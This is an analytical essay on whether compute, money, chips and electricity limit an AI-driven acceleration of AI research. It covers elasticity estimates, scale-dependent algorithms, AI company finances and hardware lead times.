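The data on research compute are a more serious problem. Because no company publishes them, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumes a constant number of near-frontier experiments. It also means that holding training compute fixed in the statistical model fixes research compute too, so only the number of employees can respond to prices. Headcount at a young AI company depends partly on how much money it has just raised and whom it can recruit. An estimate near zero is therefore weak evidence that people cannot replace experiments.

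Whitfill and Wu give one argument for preferring the near-frontier version. Adding training compute to the simpler version changed the estimate a great deal, which should not have happened if the simpler version were right. But that test relies on the same assumed ratio. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems fair.

### How low the ceiling is

In other industries, economists usually find elasticities below one. The estimates Davidson cites run from about 0.45 to 0.87, and one for American manufacturing is 0.7. When the elasticity is below one, the formula caps the speed of research with fixed compute, no matter how many researchers there are or how clever they become. The maximum is γ^(σ/(σ−1)) times the present speed. Davidson calculated it with γ at one half, while the last column uses Ho and Whitfill's two thirds.

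| Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling if γ = 1/2 | Ceiling if γ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× | 1.5× |
| 0.71 | 5.7× | 2.8× |
| 0.83 | 32× | 7.6× |
| 0.87 | 102× | 15× |
| 0.91 | 1,024× | 58× |

Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He imagines trillions of superintelligent researchers arriving today, who could optimise every part of the software, design far better experiments and invent entirely new approaches. Most of this has no equivalent in a washing machine factory. He concludes that the elasticity for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1. With γ at two thirds, though, an elasticity of 0.83 gives a ceiling of only 7.6. A sceptic who thinks compute matters more than labour can therefore accept an elasticity in Davidson's range and still expect a low ceiling.

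Davidson has other reasons to distrust the estimates from manufacturing. They come from settings where the ratio of workers to machines varied by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Most also cover only a year or so, and estimates over longer periods are higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around the input they have more of. AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks.

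The estimates also count workers without allowing for their ability. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. If so, better researchers can make much more progress with the same chips. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the formula omits this effect entirely.

Over the past decade, AI developers' experimental compute has grown by many more orders of magnitude than their staff. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor were well below one, people would have become the scarce input, and companies would have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on chips as chips got cheaper. By Ho and Whitfill's figures, OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year from 2022 to 2025 and its staff 2.3-fold, so compute's share of spending rose unless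 average pay grew by more than half every year.

A sceptic can answer that progress is limited by the number of near-frontier experiments, which now take more compute. Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the total supply of AI chips, so the world can now run far fewer of these experiments than it could ten years ago. If they were essential, progress in methods should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it has.

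There are two good replies to this argument. First, Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, points out that "small" experiments have grown too. A test on a few hundred H100s is small next to a frontier run but very large by the standards of a few years ago, and it may be large enough to show which ideas will work at scale. Second, Davidson describes a worldwide fall in the number of near-frontier experiments, but a single company can run as many as before if its research compute grows in proportion to its largest run.

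Davidson's claim that progress didn't slow is also open to question. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured progress came from methods whose benefits grow with the size of the training run, so larger runs may have hidden a slowdown in discovery.

Efficiency gains also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can test twice as many ideas on models of a given ability and run twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs double, so research effort doubles whatever the elasticity of substitution between them, and the loop accelerates if the returns exceed one. The benefit disappears if the relevant input is near-frontier experiments, because the largest run becomes more effective by the same factor as the experiments. A developer could avoid this for a while by keeping its frontier where it is and using the gain to run more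 experiments at that level. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether researchers can keep learning from experiments that shrink relative to the largest run.

Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, despite compute bottlenecks, at 10–40%. He defines such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. If methods improved threefold each year, the same increase would take more than ten years without extra chips. He expects bottlenecks to matter little until AI has multiplied research labour by several orders of magnitude, but his range of elasticities allows them to matter earlier. With γ at one half, 1,000 times the labour speeds up research 32-fold at an elasticity of 1 but only about 10-fold at 0.83.

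Doubling both inputs might not double progress either. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, observes that a second factory can make the same goods as the first, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing. Jones's equation accounts for this duplication through λ, but only as a constant discount, so it still implies that enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in any amount of time. Ho and Whitfill doubt that infinitely many copies of the AI researcher Alec Radford could produce any amount of progress in five minutes, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

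### Whether the largest advances needed large runs

If the best ideas help only in large training runs, researchers with a fixed stock of chips will miss them. *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, by Josephson and other researchers at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), divides improvements into *compute-independent* ones, which help about equally at every scale, and *compute-dependent* ones, which help a great deal in large runs but help little or even do harm in small ones.

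They used published results to estimate the factor by which each improvement cuts the compute needed for the same performance. They then tested five of the improvements on two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A factor below 1 means the improvement made training less efficient.

| Improvement | Type | Published gain | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
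| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50× | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11× | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention (each token draws on only some earlier ones) | Dependent | 4.8–7× | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention (parts of the model share memory) | Dependent | 1× | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Rotary embeddings (a way to encode word order) | Independent | 1.7× | 1.87× | 1.35× |
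| Layer normalisation (rescaling values inside the network) | Independent | 1.67× | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| FlashAttention (a better use of the chip's memory) | Independent | 1× | 1.06× | 1.00× |

FlashAttention cut the training time of the larger model from 484 minutes to 320 without reducing the number of FLOP. Multi-query attention mainly makes models cheaper to run, and its inventor tested it in 2019 on models too small to need it much.

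Josephson concluded that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, which makes an explosion on fixed hardware harder to achieve. He estimated that these advances made up perhaps 99% of the total historical gain, but that figure depends on how one combines the gains. If the published gains in the table multiply together, the compute-dependent ones account for 86–89% of the total on a log scale, close to the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues found by a different method.

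The experiments only partly support the claim. Both compute-dependent methods did better in the larger model, as the theory predicts, but neither beat the ordinary model at either size. The evidence that these methods give large gains comes entirely from other papers. The three compute-independent methods together gave a 3.5-fold gain in the smaller model but only a 1.8-fold gain in the larger one, so their benefit was not quite independent of compute. The researchers stopped each run after 50,000 of the roughly 600,000 training steps in a full run.

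The study also provides more evidence about the scale at which an improvement helps than about the scale at which someone could discover it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* acknowledges that researchers may first identify a compute-dependent idea in small experiments, and the Transformer is a good example. According to the figures in the study, the basic version took 3.3×10¹⁸ FLOP to train in 2017 and matched a competing model that took 23 times as much. One H100 running at full speed could repeat that run in about an hour. Researchers short of chips could have found the Transformer, even though its largest benefits came later in much larger runs.

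Sparse attention is better evidence for Josephson's view. It was half as efficient as the ordinary method in the smaller model, and a researcher who could run only that test would probably have dropped it. A developer with a fixed stock of chips would therefore miss some of the major improvements, though probably not all of them. How many it missed would depend on how well researchers could predict from theory which methods that fail at small scale would succeed at a larger one.

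### Methods that need ever larger runs

Scale dependence causes a further problem, because a developer may find excellent methods and lack the compute to benefit from them. The usual definition of effective compute assumes that this can't happen. If C is capability, A the quality of the methods and T the training compute, then

C = A × T

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues compare this with an extreme alternative, in which methods help only as far as there is compute to use them:

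C = min(A, T) × T

The numbers below are invented units.

| Training compute T | Methods A | C = A × T | C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |

With compute (T) fixed at 100, better methods raise capability until efficiency (A) reaches 100. Capability then stays at T², or 10,000, even if AI researchers make the methods ten times better. The elasticity of capability to efficiency drops from one to zero, which breaks the loop. If the developer then doubles its compute, capability quadruples, because the larger run can also use some of the improvements that the smaller run could not.

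In this model, growth in compute alone can look like progress in methods, as in Byrnes's example of the Transformer and the LSTM. The true relationship lies between the two formulas. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute raised to a power of less than one half, whereas the extreme model implies a power of 1 until the methods reach their limits.

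Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses Gundlach and colleagues' projections to estimate that methods improved 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 at the scale of the runs developers actually did, but only 155-fold for runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that fixed scale, efficiency doubled every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to the Transformer. Without it, methods at that scale improved by only about a factor of two in eight years.

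The gap may be even larger. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture-of-experts models as twice as efficient as ordinary ones at every scale, but Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, one 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and the other 20-fold at 10²⁰. In both studies, the gain rose with compute. Reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, since a model must succeed at some tasks before there is anything to reward, but nobody has measured this cleanly.

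Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the pattern, which is that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. A company about to use ten times as much compute has strong reason to look for methods that work well at that size, and little reason to look for ones that only improve smaller runs it will not repeat. It also would not look for methods that need a million times more compute than anyone has, since it could not test them. If compute stopped growing, researchers could look for methods that make better use of the runs they had, as academic laboratories already do. This explanation applies Acemoglu's market size effect, in which inventors work on whatever people will use most, to the choice of method.

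The NanoGPT speedrun gives this reply some support. With the hardware fixed at eight H100 chips, contestants cut the training time more than 20-fold in under two years, far faster than Forethought's fixed-compute rate. But the starting code had a lot of room for improvement, some of the gain came from using the chips more fully, and contestants borrowed ideas from better-funded researchers. The speedrun shows that methods for small runs can improve quickly when people focus on them, but not that the improvement lasts for the many doublings an accelerating loop would need.

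Forethought argues that scale dependence can count for or against an explosion. It counts against one because past progress at fixed compute was slower than people thought. It counts for one because compute would stop growing at a very large scale, not at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and nobody has fully explored the methods that work at that larger scale. An explosion that began when runs had reached 10³² FLOP might find many improvements that can't be seen at 10²⁷. Good methods also become easier to recognise as compute grows. Forethought's example is a badly built Transformer, which at today's scale might still be 100 times better than the older LSTM design, while a good one would be 1,000 times better.

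There is evidence against rapid progress on fixed chips, but it is indirect because it comes from a period when nobody was limited to fixed chips. The past rate of improvement probably overestimates what a developer could achieve without new hardware. By Forethought's figures, the estimate would be nearly double the achievable rate, and much more than double if nobody finds another improvement on the scale of the Transformer.

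### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments could resolve the dispute, but further statistical analysis of the existing data could not. They propose randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves the training method. They also propose testing how well methods discovered in small runs carry over to large ones.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising staff as well as compute, which would measure the elasticity of substitution between them directly. They also offer two cheaper alternatives. One is to use AI agents in place of human researchers. The other is to survey research managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers for doubling both would help to estimate λ.

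A survey that asks managers about doublings would reveal little about the elasticity, however. If γ is one half, doubling the researchers on fixed compute gives 1.33 times the research at an elasticity of 0.5, 1.41 times at 1 and 1.46 times at 2, and no manager can guess that accurately. A tenfold increase separates the three cases much better, giving 1.8, 3.2 and 4.3 times the research, and a hundredfold increase would make the answer obvious. Few companies could give a team 100 times as many people, but giving it 100 times as many AI agents is now feasible.

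Such an experiment would have to vary the agents' inference budget and their experimental compute separately. METR's study of the NanoGPT speedrun did not do this. METR attributed its agents' plateau to a shortage of new ideas, but the study had no group with more compute and the same number of agents, so a shortage of chips is hard to rule out. Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned to run randomised trials.

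Testing whether a method that works in small experiments also works at the frontier is harder, because it requires a frontier training run. Ho and Whitfill note that very few organisations can do one. Those organisations already collect much of the evidence, since they choose the methods for each new model based on smaller experiments and then see how the large run turns out. A developer could publish how often the best method at a hundredth of the final size was still the best at full size, without naming the method.

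## Whether revenue and investment keep paying for growth

If research slows on a fixed stock of chips, a developer can keep up its pace by buying more. Under premise 4, better models bring in the money for this, either as revenue or as investment from people who expect revenue to follow. The accounts Anthropic published in October and November 2026, before selling shares to the public, are detailed enough to trace how money from customers is spent on chips.

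### From customers to chips

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Most of the growth came from existing customers. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, consider one possible explanation, that coding agents became good enough for wide use around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. If so, a gain in capability raised revenue sharply within months, as premise 4 requires.

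Spending on compute rose too, though less steeply. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill for the first nine months of 2026 was $14.4 billion, or 329%, higher than a year before. Subtracting the first-half figures that Tom's Hardware took from the accounts gives a rough bill for each third quarter:

| | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.4 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
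| Compute and infrastructure | about $2 billion | about $5.6 billion | about $9.8 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | about $0.70 | $2.08 | about $1.70 |

Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its compute spending by about $4.3 billion, or about 80 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. The extra spending bought fewer chips than it would have a quarter earlier. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but customers wanted more than it had booked, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at a much higher price, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

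Mainly because of that purchase, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The operating loss includes a $2 billion noncash charge for matching employees' donations. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge that grows as the company becomes more valuable. Revenue therefore covered roughly everything Anthropic spent, including its research. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion.

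Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. About $70 billion falls due within 12 months, roughly a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. Cash can cover any shortfall in that first year, and the share sale in November was worth about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The later years are harder to fund. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered. To earn $1.70 for each of those dollars, Anthropic would need about $175 billion of revenue a year, about 2.6 times its third-quarter pace. Reaching that level would take about seven months at the third quarter's growth rate of 47% a quarter, and more than two years if growth fell to 50% a year.

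### OpenAI and the cloud companies

OpenAI depends much more on investors than Anthropic does. Its revenue rose by about half in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion, but it made an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. Customers therefore covered a little less than half of its spending. Anthropic's lead in revenue looks bigger than it is because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share. That difference can't account for OpenAI's loss.

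Most of the data centres belong to larger companies, whose spending is also growing faster than their income. Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had grown about 70% a year since 2023, while cash from operations had grown about 23%. On those trends, the two would meet around the third quarter of 2026, though Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that spending had already passed operating cash in the second quarter. Epoch AI's trends also show Oracle's capital spending passing its operating cash by early 2026, but Microsoft's not doing so until 2028. At Amazon, the cash left after capital spending fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web (2026).

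All five remain profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over the years it is in use. But they have used up most of their spare cash. To keep raising capital spending at this rate, they will have to borrow, sell shares or draw on reserves.

### How long a model earns

A frontier model earns well only until customers move to a better one. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated whether GPT-5 earned back its development cost during its four months as OpenAI's main model, from August to December 2025. OpenAI reports its finances only for the whole company, so they counted all of the company's revenue in that period. Revenue was about $6 billion and the compute to run the models cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of about $2 billion. Most of that profit went to salaries, marketing and offices.

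Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release. GPT-5's gross profit covered about 40% of that, and at the same monthly rate would have taken ten months to cover all of it. The four-month window is somewhat arbitrary. Including earlier work on reasoning models would make GPT-5 look worse, while crediting it with research that OpenAI reused in later models would make it look better.

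The result is also sensitive to the cost of running the model. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for inference, partners' fees and marketing. At that margin, GPT-5's $6 billion in revenue would have left about $4 billion, and payback would have taken five months.

Competition shortened GPT-5's life, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. This rewards speed, but what speed does to payback depends on how a developer achieves it. The fraction of development cost that a model earns back is

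(gross profit per month × months on sale) ÷ (research spending per month × months of development)

If better training methods halve both a model's development time and its time on sale, the fraction of its development cost that it earns back stays the same. If developers halve both times by spending twice as much on research each month, that fraction halves. A race to release models sooner therefore reduces payback when developers speed up by spending more, but not when they speed up through efficiency gains.

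Even a model that repays its cost may not earn enough to pay for the next one. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* examines an argument by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that treats each model as a separate business. Suppose each model earns twice what it cost, but each new model costs ten times as much as the last. A $100 million model earns $200 million while the company spends $1 billion on its successor, leaving an $800 million gap. A developer can pay for growth out of its own earnings only if each model earns at least as much as the next one costs. If each model earns twice its cost, the developer can double its spending each round, and investors have to pay for anything beyond that.

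*AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* concludes from similar reasoning that the losses come from rapid growth in compute and would end once that growth stopped. This seems right for Anthropic in 2026, but it doesn't hold for GPT-5, whose gross profit would not have covered OpenAI's research spending even if that spending had stayed constant. Dubach adds that the twofold return might never arrive if open models catch up within six months.

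### Borrowing against future revenue

When spending on growth exceeds earnings, lenders or investors have to cover the difference. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American data centres. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing this programme, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

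The largest part pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A company created for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money by selling the chips. The chip supplier Broadcom has promised to cover most of the remaining losses, up to $29 billion.

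| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, first part | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| Senior, second part | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| Junior | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Broadcom's promise is worth at most the 2.75-point gap between the bottom two rows to the lenders, because the gap also partly reflects the junior debt being last in line for repayment. On $24 billion, the gap comes to $660 million a year. Similar financing provided another $15.2 billion for the same programme's data centres, with Google guaranteeing part of the rent.

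Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute, since lenders put up several times Anthropic's annual revenue on the basis of future payments. The lenders and Broadcom want to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way by 2028. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt, so 20 gigawatts would cost about $760 billion, about 15 times the debt in the case study.

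The case is encouraging, but the lenders have not yet faced a borrower with disappointing growth, since Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion by May 2026. The arrangement also relies on the credit of Google and Broadcom. If demand for AI fell, both would lose sales just as their guarantees came due.

### Running out of GDP

Total spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Spending that grows several times faster than the economy must eventually reach a share that the economy cannot supply. The time this takes is

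years = ln(target share ÷ present share) ÷ ln(growth of spending ÷ growth of the economy)

with each growth rate as a yearly factor. The table starts from $1 trillion a year and from world output of $118 trillion, the World Bank's figure for 2025 in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, and lets the economy grow 5% a year.

| Yearly growth in AI spending | 5% of world output | 10% | 25% |
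|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7× (the cloud companies' trend) | 3.7 years | 5.1 years | 7.0 years |
| 2× | 2.8 years | 3.8 years | 5.3 years |
| 3× | 1.7 years | 2.4 years | 3.2 years |

The world now invests about a quarter of its output in everything, including housing, roads and factories, so AI spending would have to slow well before the last column. The bottom row matters most for the loop. Epoch AI estimates that once frontier developers use most of the world's AI chips, spending must more than double each year to keep their compute growing fourfold a year. If chips get 1.3 times cheaper a year, spending would have to triple each year.

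OpenAI and Anthropic have some room to grow before that point, because together they used only 15–20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives an example in which two companies start with a combined 20% share. If their compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow no faster than the world's. *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. At that rate, another increase as large as the one in the six years after ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years.

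The research firm IDC estimated that AI's cumulative impact on the world economy through 2031 will be $22.5 trillion, which Anthropic says is probably too low. If AI spending starts at $1 trillion in 2027 and grows 70% a year, it will total about $19 trillion by the end of 2031. That is about 84% of IDC's estimate, and most of the benefit would go to AI's users instead of the companies that own the chips. Unless IDC's estimate is far too low, spending can't keep growing that fast.

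You and Bye do a similar calculation for revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of about $105 billion in August 2026. If that tripled every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They call this a naive extrapolation, useful mainly because it implies that either growth slows within six years or AI reshapes the economy.

Some economists and forecasters expect AI to reshape the economy. AI that does people's work would add to output, which would raise the limit on AI spending. But faster growth alone would not delay reaching that limit by much. If the world economy grew 20% a year instead of 5%, AI spending that grows 1.7-fold a year would reach 10% of output after 7.1 years instead of 5.1. Spending that triples each year would get there after 2.7 years instead of 2.4.

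The reply is stronger if AI can also take over much of labour's share of output, as Barnett argued it might. The economic loop would then add to the loops in research. But the extra output comes only after developers have bought the chips, the chips are running and businesses have reorganised around them, so somebody has to finance the years in between.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, builds this reasoning into a forecast. In its model, investment grows faster once AI has shown that it can do valuable work, then levels off at a maximum share of world output. Meanwhile, automation raises output and speeds up research. Davidson's median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them.

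Investors have since spent earlier than that sequence suggests. Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023, when language models still did little paid work, and the cloud companies' capital spending has grown steadily at 70% a year since. Revenue jumped later, with the combined sales of OpenAI and Anthropic growing about threefold in 2024, more than fourfold in 2025, and 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. Davidson was right that spending would grow to a noticeable share of the economy, but much of it was made in the expectation that AI would become useful.

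### Money that depends on expectations

Anthropic books most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, and its compute spending grows about fourfold a year, so it has to sign contracts for four to eight times its current rate of spending. Suppose a developer has revenue of $10 billion a year, expects $30 billion next year and signs for $20 billion of compute for that year. If revenue reaches only $15 billion, its compute bill will exceed its revenue by $5 billion, before it pays any staff.

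Revenue forecasts can miss by billions of dollars. According to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion in October 2026, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. A shortfall at one company also affects others. Amazon and Google are Anthropic's investors, suppliers, resellers and rivals (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*), so some of the money they invest comes back to them as sales. If Anthropic bought less compute, they would lose revenue and their shares in Anthropic would lose value.

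Some of the investment is a bet on the loop. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails to do this. If investors came to doubt that the loop was strong enough, they would provide less money for chips, which would weaken the loop. Amodei expects a stall in progress to cause a one-time loss, after which the business returns to its earlier scale. That seems optimistic for a company with five-year leases, because it would still owe payments long after growth had stopped.

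If investment fell, the chips already in place would remain. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute has just tripled in a year, and spending then stays flat while chips get 1.3 times cheaper annually. The stock would grow 1.9-fold the next year, 1.6-fold the year after and 1.5-fold in the third. Developers could still train larger models, but spending would contribute less to the loop each year, and research would have to make up a growing part of the difference.

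## Limits from chips, power and construction

Turning money into compute can take years at the scale developers now want, because someone has to make the chips, construct a building for them and supply it with electricity. If supply can't keep up with spending, the loop slows down however much customers and investors are willing to pay.

### From chip factory to data centre

An AI chip such as Nvidia's B300 combines logic dies, which do the calculations, with stacks of *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which hold data and feed it to the logic at high speed. In *advanced packaging*, the manufacturer joins these parts on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced logic dies and does the packaging for the leading AI chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.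 Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before.

Waits become much longer once existing factories, buildings and power lines are full. The table combines Epoch AI's 2025 estimates with figures for the American electricity grid from the magazine Works in Progress and from Epoch AI's 2024 study of how far AI training could scale.

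| What a developer needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Chips to rent in an existing data centre | Almost none |
| Tens of thousands of chips to buy | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre with its own power plant | 2–3 years |
| More equipment in an existing chip factory | About 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |
| A grid connection for a new power plant | About 4.5 years |
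| A new transmission line | About 10 years |

Spending more shortens a wait quickly only where other customers are using some of the capacity. In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic dies for their AI chips. Most of the rest went into products such as phones and PCs, so the four companies could have outbid other customers for more, in principle up to eight times as many. For packaging and memory, Epoch AI found that the four companies already used over 90% of the supply, so outbidding everyone else would have gained them at most 11% more.

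Beyond that point, output grows only when manufacturers install new production lines. The Dutch company ASML, which makes most of the important equipment for these lines, takes 12 to 18 months to deliver it. Manufacturers then have to install the machines and learn to make chips on them with few defects.

The main bottleneck in AI chip production has changed as manufacturers have expanded. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), it was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then nearly doubled its packaging capacity, and memory became the bottleneck. All three memory makers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the ASML machines, but analysts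 still expect the memory shortage to last through 2027. Logic dies are likely to become a more serious limit over the next few years, because Nvidia's next chips, Rubin, move to the 3-nanometre process and AI will take a larger share of advanced factory capacity.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the lead time. Investors who want to see returns from one stage before funding the next would therefore wait longer each time. OpenAI's compute was worth over $15 billion and growing about 2.2-fold a year. If that trend continued, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch estimated that longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

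That slowdown has not shown up yet. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. The largest data centres now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Building times have been more flexible than the table suggests. Building times for chip factories have not yet been tested in the same way, because AI companies have mostly relied on expanding existing factories.

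### How fast capacity is growing

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before the Rubin chips arrive.

*From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, an essay from Second Thoughts, helps explain why AI moved so fast in 2023. Before ChatGPT, manufacturers made close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games. They could quickly switch factories to AI chips, but could do so only once because the switch used up the spare capacity.

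These figures are for new chips. Epoch AI estimated earlier that the total stock of AI computing power had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If new additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the growth of the stock will also settle at about 2.5-fold a year. It is already close, at 2.6-fold in the most recent year Epoch AI measured.

Over the same year, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Chips have to read a model's parameters from memory again for each token it generates, so memory speed limits how much text they can produce. Newer chips have improved more in memory and in the links between chips than in FLOP per second, and Epoch AI's new index of inference capacity counts all three. Epoch AI expects the 4.6-fold annual growth to slow.

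This difference means that developers can add AI researchers faster than they can add experiments. Training processes text in parallel, so it depends more on raw calculation speed, which grew only 2.6-fold. If experiments limit research as much as the sceptics believe, much of the 4.6-fold growth in AI labour will add little.

Demand for AI seems to be growing faster than either. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how much text the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips, about 40% of all AI computing power, could produce in late 2025 with a large open model, Kimi K2.6. They could produce 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, 6 billion for typical coding agents and 500 million for very long inputs. It estimated that demand would be 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple do.

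Supply was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that Google and other companies processed was growing about tenfold. If both trends continue, demand will overtake supply, which grows from the 6 billion mark, after about five months on the highest demand estimate and about three years on the lowest. The calculation doesn't count chips other than Blackwell, which would push the date back, or subtract the chips that developers need for training, which would bring it forward. Token growth is also an imperfect measure of demand, because a token from a small model needs far less computing than one from a large model, and nobody outside the companies knows the mix.

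Developers are already acting as if chips are scarce. Anthropic has cut usage limits at peak hours, and it paid much more than usual for short-term computing capacity in the third quarter of 2026.

A shortage raises the value of a compute multiplier, because a developer can't simply buy more chips. If its supply of compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a 20% increase takes about 2.4 months and doubling takes about nine, so a multiplier of 2 brings the next model about nine months closer. Epoch AI expects a crunch to push companies towards more efficient ways of serving models in particular. But paying customers and researchers compete for the same chips, so a developer that gives more of them to customers has fewer left for the experiments that find the next multiplier.

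### Whether electricity is the limit

American data centres have trouble getting power mainly because connecting to the grid takes so long. Before a new power plant or data centre can connect, the grid operator has to study how it would change the flow of power and whether the network needs upgrades. Operators take requests in the order they arrive, and the queue has grown. The median power plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months by 2023, according to Works in Progress. New transformers can take another two years to arrive. Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues argue in *US Grid Constraints* (2026) that the grid can't add capacity fast enough for the largest buyers.

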